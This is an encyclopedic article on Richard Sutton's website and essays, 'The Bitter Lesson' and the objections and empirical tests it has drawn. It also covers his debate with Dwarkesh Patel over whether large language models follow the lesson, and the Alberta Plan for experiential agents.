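# Incomplete Ideas: Richard Sutton's website, "The Bitter Lesson" and his case for AI succession

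## Richard Sutton, his website and its essays

Incomplete Ideas is the personal website of Richard Sutton, an American-born Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. In this branch of artificial intelligence (AI), a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The site holds short dated essays, a free textbook and a long list of talks. Its best-known page is "The Bitter Lesson", a March 2019 essay on why AI methods that exploit growing computing power tend to overtake methods that rely on human expertise. On the home page, Sutton says he aims to find "general computational principles underlying what we mean by intelligence". He starts from the interaction between an agent (anything that senses and acts) and its environment, and writes of this interaction that "in some sense it is the only thing that is real".

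Most of the essays are a page or two long, and Sutton did not finish all of them. "Subjective Knowledge" (April 2001) breaks off in a list of reminders to himself, including "McCarthy quote". Other sites, including course pages at Iowa State University, keep copies of many essays, so the surest way to identify one is by title and date. The textbook is *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), which Sutton wrote with Andrew Barto, his doctoral supervisor. The first edition came out in 1998, and the second is about twice as long. The talks range from lectures on particular algorithms to "AI Succession" (July 2023), about power passing from people to AI. A Korean blog post, *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*, reproduces the list with dates and many of the abstracts.

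### Reinforcement learning

In supervised learning, a person supplies examples with the right answers, and the system learns to extend them to new cases. A reinforcement learner isn't given the right answers, so it has to try actions and see what follows. The consequences may come late, so a chess player can lose on move 40 because of move 12. The learner also has to keep trying actions that look second-best, or it would never find out if one of them was better.

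A reinforcement learning agent receives a reward, a single number, at each step, and its whole task is to make the total as large as possible. Sutton and Barto compare reward to pleasure and pain. Sutton also holds that every goal can be thought of as maximizing total reward. He calls this "the reward hypothesis" and puts it first among fourteen principles of intelligence, some of which he admits to stating in "radical, absolutist, and reductionist terms".

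Reward measures how good the present moment is, which is a poor guide to action. A quiet chess move brings no reward and may still win the game. So most reinforcement learning systems also learn a value function, a prediction of the total future reward from a given situation, and choose the actions that lead to situations of high value. Values are much harder to come by than rewards, because the learner has to estimate them from its own experience. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton set out in a paper of 1988, does this by comparing each prediction with the next, better-informed one. The rule is:

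V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current situation and s′ is the next one, V(s) and V(s′) are their estimated values, and r is the reward received in moving from s to s′. The discount γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts relative to immediate reward. The step size α (alpha) sets how far a single experience moves the estimate.

Suppose a chess program receives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, so the value of a position is its estimated chance of winning. The program estimates the value of the present position at 0.50, and play leads to a position with an estimated value of 0.70. The move brings no reward, so r = 0, and there is no discounting, so γ = 1. The quantity in brackets is 0 + 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. With α = 0.1, the program adds a tenth of that, 0.02, to the value of the earlier position, raising it to 0.52. It makes this update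 while the game is still going on, without outside feedback on whether the earlier position was good.

Sutton and Barto describe this as learning "a guess from a guess". It can work because the program receives a real reward at the end of the game, and over many games that information moves back, position by position, towards the opening. Mathematicians have proved that, for a fixed way of behaving, the estimates converge on the true values if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, though most of the proofs cover only programs that keep a separate entry for every situation.

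The obvious alternative is to wait for the final outcome and adjust every earlier estimate towards it. A small example in the textbook shows the drawback. Suppose there are eight recorded runs. One starts in state A, moves to B with no reward and ends with no reward. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1. B therefore seems to be worth 6/8, or 0.75. Judging by final outcomes gives A a value of 0, which fits the data perfectly, because the only run through A ended with no reward. Temporal-difference learning gives A a value of 0.75, because A led to B. If what happens next depends only on the present state, the second estimate should be more accurate on future runs. When Sutton and Barto wrote, nobody had proved that the temporal-difference method learns faster in general, though in practice it usually does on tasks with an element of chance.

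### Career

Sutton earned his first degree, in psychology, from Stanford University in 1978. He finished his doctorate under Barto at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 1984, then worked in the laboratories of the telephone companies GTE and AT&T. In 2003 he became a professor at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, where he helped set up the Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. He is also chief scientific advisor to the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). From 2017 to 2023 he worked for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and helped launch its Edmonton office.

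In 2023 he joined Keen Technologies, which the video-game programmer John Carmack had founded to pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human abilities. Amii called the partnership Keen's first public milestone since the company announced its initial funding in August 2022. Keen stayed small, and its slide deck *Research Directions* lists six researchers, including Sutton and Carmack.

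In March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery announced that Sutton and Barto had won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. In an interview Amii released for the occasion, *TURING AWARD WINNER Richard S. Sutton in Conversation with Cam Linke* (2025), Sutton says, "There are no authorities in science." On 13 July 2026 he announced that he was leaving Keen to found a company, Oak Lab, with his colleague Khurram Javed. Oak Lab aims to build an agent that keeps learning for as long as it runs. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes Sutton as saying that the current methods of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies most of today's AI, are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas".

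### The verification principle

Sutton had long been dissatisfied with the field, and in four days of November 2001 he wrote three short pieces on what was wrong with it. In *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, Sutton (2001) complains that researchers had come to admire complex systems that worked mainly because a designer understood something about one particular problem. He grants that this may be good engineering. But he thinks the objective of AI is to make the system responsible for its own decisions and organisation, because a system that depends on manual tuning cannot grow beyond what a few programmers can hold in their heads.

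He then asks the reader to imagine a system that has a lot of ordinary knowledge (how to move around, what a bagel looks like, that people have feet) and combines it as needed. Some of that knowledge will be wrong. In 2001, people nearly always found the errors, because correcting a fact by hand is easier than building a machine that notices the mistake.

Three days later, Sutton (2001) proposed a remedy in *Verification, The Key to AI*. He writes that an AI system can build up knowledge and keep it correct "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". He calls this the verification principle and explains it with games. Many early chess programs contained rules from their programmers about which moves suit which positions. There were too many kinds of position, the rules interfered with one another, and the programs became brittle. Programs that searched ahead replaced them.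 Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, needed no advice about moves, because it could follow a move's consequences and check whether they led to a good position.

Deep Blue could not search to the end of the game, so it had to score the positions where its search stopped, using a function that people had tuned. It had no way to detect a wrong score. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro, learned its scores by temporal-difference learning and used a neural network to apply what it learned to similar positions. It had to generalise in this way because backgammon has about 10^20 positions, and no program could visit more than a tiny fraction of them. TD-Gammon reached the level of the world's best players.

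The contrast between TD-Gammon and Deep Blue is good but not entirely clean. People gave TD-Gammon the rules of backgammon and the definition of a win, and Tesauro's stronger versions also used board features he had designed by hand. Deep Blue, meanwhile, beat Kasparov with hand-tuned scores. The example still supports Sutton's claim, which is about growth. Experts could tune a scoring function for chess because chess is a small, closed world.

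Outside games, even the consequences of an action are uncertain. Sutton's example is taking a bagel to Leslie's office without knowing whether she will be there. Planning programs of the time assumed that someone had correctly entered the outcome of every action by hand, although Sutton points out that such knowledge may be most of what a system has. His main target was Cyc, Doug Lenat's project to record common-sense knowledge in a huge database of statements that people entered and maintained. Cyc could contain the fact that birds have wings but had no way of checking it. Sutton's slogan for the resulting limit is "Never program anything bigger than your head".

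In an untitled note of 14 November, Sutton (2001) considers how a machine could check such things. He distinguishes two easily confused things, grounded knowledge and knowledge the machine can correct itself. Knowledge is grounded when it connects to sensing and acting, so a robot's idea of a doorway is grounded if its camera routines can pick out doorways. That alone does not let the robot correct itself. If it labels something a doorway and then cannot get through, it learns nothing from the failure unless another routine registers the failure and adjusts the label. In Sutton's example, a detector that responds to the sight of chairs depends on people to tell it which things are chairs, whereas a robot that can try to sit, and measure whether it succeeded, can improve its own recogniser of "sittable" things.

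This works well for chairs. It is less clear how a machine could check that Springfield is the capital of Illinois, one of Sutton's own examples of database knowledge, except by asking people or reading what they have written. Somebody also still has to decide what counts as success at sitting. The principle makes the designer responsible for the tests and rewards by which the system judges its knowledge, rather than for the knowledge itself. That is a large gain if the tests are few and the knowledge is vast, as Sutton expects. He was still applying the principle in June 2026, when he argued that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate its own outputs, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

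### Knowledge as prediction

Sutton had already suggested a form that checkable knowledge might take. In "Mind Is About Conditional Predictions" (March 2000), he proposes that much, perhaps most, of what people know consists of predictions conditional on the situation in which one makes them, a way of behaving, and an event that settles whether they were right. "If I walk to the corner and wait, a bus will take me home within an hour" is an example. A machine can check such a prediction without a person interpreting anything, by behaving in the stated way until the event occurs and comparing the result with the prediction.

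The bus example also shows why the settling event matters. A table could instead list a one-in-six chance of the bus arriving in each ten-minute slot. If no bus had come by 12:55, the table would still list one in six for the last slot, though the bus would by then be certain to come. A list of separate chances leaves out how the probabilities depend on one another. A prediction about the moment of arrival, that it will be one o'clock or earlier, expresses this dependence in a single statement.

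Sutton returned to long-range prediction in "The One-Step Trap" (2024), which, like the early essays, argues against one common mistake in a few paragraphs. The mistake is to think that a system need only learn to predict the next step and can work out everything later by repeating that prediction. This would work if the one-step predictions were perfect, but otherwise their errors accumulate. For example, a model that predicts each minute correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, will get a whole hour right only about 55% of the time. When outcomes also depend on chance, the problem is worse because the possible futures branch at each step and their number grows exponentially. Sutton proposes learning predictions over longer periods directly, as with the bus.

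"Subjective Knowledge" (April 2001) gives the philosophy behind these ideas. Sutton argues that an agent directly knows only its experience, meaning its own sensations and actions, and that the physical world is its best hypothesis to explain them. He does not deny that the world exists, but he wants AI researchers to express knowledge in terms the agent itself has access to. He says of the project, "Perhaps it is impossible, but it should be tried". In a 2022 talk on the role of experience in AI, he still considered the project unfinished and listed world knowledge as the last of four steps and potentially the biggest.

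"The Definition of Intelligence" (July 2016) uses AI founder John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton adds that a system has a goal if an observer can understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanism. A thermostat therefore has the goal of keeping the room warm for a householder, but has no goal for the engineer repairing it. On this view intelligence comes in degrees, and thermostats and corporations have some. This seems slightly at odds with the reward hypothesis, in which the goal is a number that the agent receives regardless of who is observing. But Sutton notes alongside his fourteen principles that "is" may be read as "is well thought of as", which leaves room to reconcile the two.

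In the same year he began to base his case against hand-built knowledge on the history of AI. In the abstract of his October 2016 talk at the University of Toronto, "The Future of Artificial Intelligence Belongs to Search and Learning", he described the field's longest trend as being towards cheaper computation, and so towards methods that can use it. He first presented "The Bitter Lesson" in public on 6 April 2018, eleven months before the essay appeared.

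## The argument of "The Bitter Lesson" and the objections to it

Sutton (2019) opens *The Bitter Lesson*, dated 13 March, by stating that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately ...". He means techniques, such as search and learning, that keep improving with more computation and are not designed for one particular subject.

Sutton's argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. The best-known part of this trend is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He thinks most researchers plan as though the computation available to them were fixed. If it were, building in human knowledge of the subject would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available,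 and methods that can use it outperform those that can't.

Sutton grants that a researcher could both build in human knowledge and pursue methods that scale with computation. He thinks this rarely works out, partly because time is limited and people become attached to the approach they have invested in. Hand-built knowledge also tends to complicate a system and make it harder to scale. This last reason matters most, because it would apply even to a researcher with unlimited time and no attachment to either approach. In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he admitted that he was "speculating" about the psychology.

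Some invented figures illustrate how quickly the general method could catch up. Suppose a hand-built program performs as well today as a general program would with ten times the computation. If computation per dollar doubles every 18 months, the general program will catch up in about five years, when the same money buys ten times as much computation as today. After ten years, it will buy about 100 times as much.

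The illustration assumes that the hand-built program doesn't improve as computers get cheaper. If its built-in knowledge instead made every unit of computation ten times as useful, the program would gain from cheaper computers too, and the general program would never catch up. So falling prices alone don't establish Sutton's conclusion. He also needs to show that built-in knowledge eventually stops helping, and his evidence for that is historical. He writes that researchers have often built knowledge into their systems, and that this always helps in the short term. In the long run, he argues, progress levels off and the breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search and learning instead.

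### The four cases

Sutton's first example is chess. Most computer chess researchers had worked on programs that used human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by relying on massive search. They objected that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played. Sutton sees the same pattern in Go about 20 years later. Researchers first put enormous effort into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search, and all of it proved "irrelevant, or worse" once others applied search at scale. Learning a value function through self-play was also very important.

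In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of an unseen sequence of states and estimate the probabilities from data. The statistical methods won, and deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge of speech. In computer vision, researchers once looked for edges, simple solid shapes or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small patches of an image. Neural networks that learn their own features have replaced all of these methods.

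Sutton had made much the same argument a few years earlier in *Creating Human-level AI*, a set of slides for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. Under the title "We have seen this story before", he lists chess, Go, natural language processing and visual object recognition. In each case, he writes, "we thought" that human ideas or human-written rules were key, but something else turned out to be. The slides also contain the later essay's advice. They distinguish "design", which means using our intuitions about our own intelligence to engineer a similar one, from "meta-design", which means designing only general principles and algorithms and letting computation and data determine the rest. According to Sutton, design has always been more appealing in the short run and meta-design more successful in the long run.

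The slides are in some ways more carefully worded than the essay. They credit Deep Blue's success to "big, efficient, heuristic search", and Deep Blue's heuristics, or rules of thumb, were hand-tuned scores. They also give much of the credit for progress in language and vision to large data sets, whereas the essay puts computation first.

Nielsen, a writer on science and computing, expands on the point about Deep Blue in rough notes on the essay. The program scored positions using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert analysis of games that its predecessors had lost. One concerned a rook standing behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn, and Deep Blue's builders said it was critically important in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen calls the machine a hybrid of deep search and deep chess knowledge. That seems right, and it makes the 1997 match a weaker example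 than Sutton suggests. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero supports his argument better, because it started with only the rules of chess, learned by playing against itself, and soon surpassed every human player.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power they used. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points, enough for an expected score of about 80% in a match. Computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in playing strength. This supports Sutton, but programmers also improved over those decades, and a correlation cannot fully separate their contribution from that of the hardware. According to a study the paper cites, a modern chess program running on a single personal computer from 1994 would have played at Kasparov's level,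 years before Deep Blue and with far less computing power. Better ideas could therefore have replaced a great deal of hardware if they had been known at the time.

The history of Go calls for similar caution. One of Sutton's slides plots the strength of Go programs since the arrival of Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by sampling many possible continuations, and extends the line to a computer world champion in 2025. AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. It combined search with neural networks, and Thompson and colleagues estimate that it used roughly 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue. The early win supports Sutton in one way, since learning made the difference. But the trend line already allowed for steady growth in computing power, so the win came nine years ahead of it because of a new method and DeepMind's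 willingness to pay for more hardware.

### History, explanation and advice

Sutton claims that general methods overtook hand-built ones in these fields because computation kept getting cheaper, and he advises researchers to stop building what we know into AI systems. His advice could be wrong even if his account of the history is right, for example if computation stopped getting cheaper.

Sutton also bases this advice on a second lesson, that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He says researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, because these are part of an outside world whose complexity is endless. They should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture that complexity. This extends his 2001 verification principle, which says that a system can maintain only the knowledge it can check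 for itself. The second lesson does not depend on the price of computation, because the world would be too complicated to describe by hand even if chips never improved again. But it goes much further than the history behind it, since the defeat of hand-built features in computer vision does not show that every simple idea about space is useless.

Nielsen complains that "ultimately" is not very informative, because it could mean five years or a hundred. He guesses, admitting that he has no evidence, that in 1997 Deep Blue would have trounced a program built like AlphaZero. Sutton could accept this, since he says that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. The essay therefore gives little guidance to an engineer with a product to deliver next year. It suits people who, like Sutton, want to understand intelligence and can wait.

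Some readers take Sutton's advice further than he does. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, an ICLR blog post, distinguishes a "soft" reading, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation, from a "hard" reading, that scale is all you need. Sutton's text supports only the soft reading, because somebody still has to invent the methods that scale. He also doesn't tell researchers to avoid narrow problems. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) endorses the lesson and adds that knowing about a subject differs from concentrating on it. As computation grows, the builders of a protein-folding system need to know less about proteins, but the system still benefits from working only on proteins.

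### Where the human work goes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week later with *A Better Lesson*, which argues that human ingenuity has only moved to places where Sutton doesn't count it. His best example is convolution, the central technique in the image-recognition networks of the time. A convolutional network applies the same small detector at every position in a picture, so what it learns about a cat in one corner also works in another. People designed it that way because they knew that objects can appear anywhere. Brooks writes that making a network learn this for itself would take many orders of magnitude more computation.

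Sutton writes approvingly that modern networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". This is hard to reconcile with his second lesson, since convolution is a simple idea about space and he names space among the things to leave out. The best defence is that convolution is a single fact that is true of nearly all photographs and doesn't have to be extended for each new kind of object, whereas Deep Blue's features were numerous and useful only in chess. But this defence makes Sutton's rule a matter of degree, in which a little built-in knowledge is fine if it is true enough and applies widely enough.

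Later developments better fit the rule as he wrote it. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, now works well on images without convolution. It usually starts by cutting the image into patches, so it still builds in some knowledge of images, though less than convolution does.

Brooks makes the same argument about data. He describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. He says no person would do this, because people know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in any light. Engineers could build that ability in, or collect enough labelled pictures for the network to learn it. But people would still supply the knowledge by labelling the pictures, and Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to say the system learned without them.

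A good reply to part of this objection is that designing a network that can learn thousands of subjects, though human work, is exactly the work Sutton recommends. The charge of built-in knowledge is fair for labels, however, because a person who labels a million photographs has told the machine what is in each one. The chair detector in Sutton's 2001 note had the same weakness. The objection has less force against a program like AlphaZero, which generates its own games, and a good deal against systems trained on text that people wrote.

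Brooks also objects to the resources that computation requires. He writes that large training runs were already beyond the reach of most university departments in 2019, and that a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for computation, compared with 20 for a human brain. He reports that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip stretching from one year to twenty. With a twenty-year doubling time, the tenfold advantage in the earlier illustration would last about 66 years instead of five. Nielsen expects a gentler slowdown. He guesses that specialised chips and three-dimensional construction could still increase computation per dollar by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades, and he notes that organisations can also spend more.

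The cost objection is serious because Thompson and colleagues found that computing power had to grow exponentially to produce steady, linear improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. A constant budget can pay for this growth while the price of computing falls exponentially. If prices stop falling, the budget has to grow exponentially instead, and Sutton's explanation would then hold only for those who could keep paying.

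### Scope and selection

Nielsen observes that nobody builds operating systems or pocket calculators by deep learning, and that better algorithms have contributed far more than faster chips to factoring large whole numbers. He anticipates the reply that these are not AI problems, and thinks it defines AI as whatever people have failed to program by hand, which would make the lesson true almost by definition. He is right about that danger, though Sutton never claimed to cover all of computing. The factoring example suggests that the lesson weakens where a problem has an exact structure that people can work out.

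A related objection is that Sutton chose cases that fit his argument. All four are successes for general methods, and he doesn't list the fields he drew them from. Two are board games, in which a program can generate unlimited practice using only computation. *The human knowledge loophole* calls this feature misleading, because in language someone has to write every text. Weather prediction would have been a harder case for Sutton. Thompson and colleagues estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power improved three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree, yet for most of that history forecasters ran programs built on the known physics of the atmosphere. These programs were full of human knowledge and kept improving with computation for decades, which Sutton says tends not to happen.

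### Tests of the lesson

One way to avoid relying on selected cases is to use a larger sample. In *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, Yousefi and Collins (2024) randomly sampled about 200 papers per year, from 2005 to 2024, from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), a leading conference in the field. Three language models used the titles and abstracts to score each paper from 0 to 10 on five aspects of agreement with Sutton's essay. Scores for "learning over engineering" and "scalability with computation" rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020. Scores for search showed no similar rise.

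They then compared each paper's total score with its citations. Before 2015, the score explained at most 5% of the variation in citations within any year. In 2015 it explained 17%, and each extra point on the 50-point scale was associated with about 15% more citations. The relationship was weaker in most later years and absent in 2021. This confirms that vision researchers moved the way Sutton describes, but citations measure what researchers valued, which may differ from what worked. No human experts checked the scores, and hindsight may have biased them, because the models' training data probably included information about which papers had become famous.

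In *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) tested three specialist remedies for overestimation in reinforcement learning against general techniques for neural networks. They studied actor-critic agents, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic learns their value by temporal-difference learning. Critics tend to overestimate these values because training pushes the actor towards actions the critic mistakenly rates too highly. The most common specialist remedy is to train two critics and use the lower estimate. The general techniques included layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, and periodic resets, which wipe the network so that it learns again from stored experience.

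The researchers built 64 agents from combinations of these techniques and ran each ten times on 14 simulated robot tasks from two benchmarks. The general techniques mostly did better than the specialised ones. Layer normalisation reduced overestimation more than the remedies designed to reduce it, and it helped agents learn to make a simulated dog trot and run, which comparable agents had failed to do. However, it did very poorly on the benchmark in which a robot arm handles objects. The two-critic remedy helped with walking and running but also worsened results on the robot-arm tasks. All the agents were variants of a single algorithm, which is another limitation. The result favours general techniques over specialised ones, but it bears on Sutton's claim only indirectly, because none of the specialised remedies contained any knowledge of the robots being controlled.

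Two studies from October 2025 bear more directly on Sutton's argument. Both concern neural networks that predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. When a molecule is rotated, the forces rotate with it and the energy stays the same. Designers can build this symmetry into a network or let the network learn it. Sutton lists symmetries among the things that designers should not build in.

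Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks with different amounts of built-in symmetry on up to 34 million molecular structures. In each case the error fell in proportion to C^(−γ), where C is the computation used in training, so a larger γ (gamma) means that extra computation reduces the error faster. The network with no built-in symmetry had a γ of 0.14, so ten times the computation cut its error by about 28%. The network with the most elaborate symmetry had a γ of 0.40, so the same increase cut its error by about 60%. This network had the lower error from the start and its advantage grew with computation, whereas Sutton describes built-in knowledge leading to a plateau. Rewarding an ordinary network for respecting the symmetry, without building it in, left γ unchanged.

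Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion more favourable to Sutton's argument in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*. They gave an unmodified Transformer only the positions and types of the atoms and a few overall properties such as charge. It learned to give nearby atoms more weight than distant ones, and in its early layers the weight fell off roughly with the square of the distance, as electrostatic force does. The weight was mostly on atoms within a range that matched the cut-off designers of specialised networks set by hand. With a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the Transformer was about as accurate on some measures as a physics-based network trained with the same amount of computation. The physics-based network was of the same type as the best performer in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study.

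The two results conflict less than they seem to. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out ordinary Transformers because training them had proved unstable, so their low γ may reflect a weak general method. Kreiman and colleagues matched the physics-based network at only one level of computation, so we can't tell from their result which of the two would gain more from a further tenfold increase. Both studies used far less computation than goes into a large language model. For now, rotational symmetry is the best candidate for knowledge worth building in, since it is exact, takes one line to state and holds for every molecule. In Nielsen's notes, Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggests a similar general rule, that the lesson applies more where knowledge of the subject is weak or hard to express mathematically.

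Sutton claims less for the lesson than many of his readers do. In the 2025 interview, Patel asked him to imagine a time when AI systems do AI research. The supply of expert labour would then grow as fast as computation, and hand-crafting might make sense again. Sutton at first resisted, pointing out that AlphaZero had improved on AlphaGo by doing without human knowledge. He then dismissed the question, saying that the bitter lesson is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and that the pattern of the past 70 years need not continue for the next 70.

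## Do large language models follow the lesson?

Sutton published "The Bitter Lesson" before large language models came to dominate AI research. These models are neural networks that first learn to predict text, mostly written by people, in a phase called pretraining, and then usually go through further training. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he had written down an idea similar to Sutton's in 2017, in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He said of Sutton's later essay, "The hypothesis is basically the same."

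Amodei gives data a larger role than Sutton does. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he thinks seven things matter: computing power, the amount of data, its quality and range, the length of training, an objective that scales, and two technical conditions related to normalisation. Two of the seven concern data, which for language models has mostly been human writing.

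Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake large language models, because the models depend on human writing. That would make language models one more instance of the lesson. In his September 2025 interview with Patel, he agreed that they use massive computation, but called them "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He still called them an amazing scientific breakthrough in a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and put the skilled use of language at 20 or 25 percent of intelligence.

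Text is an unusual kind of built-in knowledge because a training set can grow by a billion words without making the program more complicated. Deep Blue's engineers, by contrast, had to design and tune thousands of chess features, each of which added complexity. So one of Sutton's main reasons for distrusting human knowledge, that it makes systems harder to scale, hardly applies to text. His case against language models rests on two other claims, that the supply of useful text will run out and that learning to predict text is the wrong kind of learning.

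### Predicting people and predicting the world

Sutton told Patel that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel objected that you could ask a model how a user will respond. Sutton replied that the model would answer but would not be surprised if the user did something else, and would not change as a result. He also said that language models have no goal, so nothing makes one reply right and another wrong.

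Sutton is right that an ordinary chatbot's weights, the adjustable connection strengths in its network, stay fixed while people use it. But a model can adapt within a conversation by using what came earlier in it, and Patel gave the example of a model that abandons a failing approach to a mathematics problem. Sutton dismissed this in both interviews. Yet a footnote in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) allows that an agent may adapt "by any means", including in context. By that definition, today's models differ from experiential learners partly in how much they can learn and how long they keep it.

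Patel's main proposal was to use pretraining as a base for trial-and-error learning. A model trained on human text gets some answers right from the start, so there is something to reward. Sutton conceded that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be harmful in principle, but said that "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad".

"Always" is too strong. AlphaZero's improvement on AlphaGo fits Sutton's account, but AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind, fits Patel's. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as an agent inspired by AlphaZero that searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Silver and Sutton present AlphaProof as an early success for learning from experience, but they also report that it started with around 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians before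 generating 100 million more.

The two men also disagreed about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and safely eat a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with squirrels. His best argument was that a child can hear the word "Paris", but nobody can show the child which movements of its own tongue will produce it, so imitation cannot be the whole of learning. This is not a reason to avoid starting a machine on text, because a machine that outputs words has no tongue to control.

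### The argument from data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, turn the criticism into a forecast about data. They divide recent AI into three periods. In the first, reinforcement learning mastered games and other simulated tasks with clear rewards but did not carry over to open-ended problems. In the second, models trained on human data could handle a much wider range of tasks but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect agents in the third period to combine that range with the ability to discover knowledge, by learning mostly from their own interactions.

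In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that strong models have used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could improve them. That data doesn't contain theorems and inventions that no one has come up with yet. A fixed procedure for generating artificial data would not help for long, because the agent would outgrow it. An agent that learns from experience can face harder problems as it improves, as AlphaZero does when it plays a stronger version of itself.

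Silver and Sutton also imagine that a model trained on the thinking of people 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, while one trained on the thinking of people 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People got from spirits to mechanics by making predictions and running experiments. A system that only imitates people, however clever, would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". This is a persuasive argument against relying on imitation alone, but it doesn't show that old texts would be a bad place to begin, since Newton read his predecessors before he improved on them.

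The paper therefore supports a long period of learning after pretraining more strongly than it supports skipping pretraining. Silver's later remarks support the same conclusion. He left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which the British government fund Sovereign AI backed in April 2026 (Sovereign AI, 2026). In an announcement by the chipmaker NVIDIA, he says that researchers have "largely solved the easier problem" of building systems that know what humans know, and that discovering new knowledge is the harder problem.

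Another reason Sutton thinks no training set will ever be enough is what he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents with equally complex minds. Every agent must therefore rely on approximations, and it does best to fit them to the part of the world it is in. A new employee, for example, has to learn what the company's clients like, because nobody could have put that in a textbook.

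For the same reason, Sutton told Sequoia Capital that training on synthetic data, which developers generate by computer, is "a big mistake". Any simulator is tiny compared with the world, and people have to decide whether its output is good. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, pointed out that several self-driving car companies had trained largely in simulation and done well. Javed answered that teams of engineers had to correct those simulators whenever they differed from real roads, and that an agent should learn and correct its own simulator. That is a good argument about the cost of human labour, but it implies that synthetic data can work where somebody pays for that labour.

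### The Alberta Plan and OaK

The alternative Sutton described to Patel is an agent with four parts. It has a value function and a policy, which chooses what to do in the present situation. Perception turns the stream of sensations into a summary of where the agent is now, which Sutton calls its state. A transition model predicts the consequences of the agent's actions. Sutton's example is Patel's knowledge of how to get from California to Edmonton, where they recorded the interview. The agent learns the transition model from everything it senses, so a sparse reward doesn't limit how much it can learn.

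Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022), in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, set out twelve steps towards such an agent, to take five to ten years. They rule out special training periods, so if the agent learns or plans, it does so at every moment of its life. The plan begins with a deliberately easy problem, in which a learner with fixed inputs tracks a slowly changing target. They write that basic questions are open even here, such as how a program should set a separate step size for each input so that it learns quickly about the relevant ones and slowly about the rest. Later steps add prediction, control and planning. The eleventh is a complete system called Oak, and in the twelfth one agent enhances the abilities of another, possibly a person.

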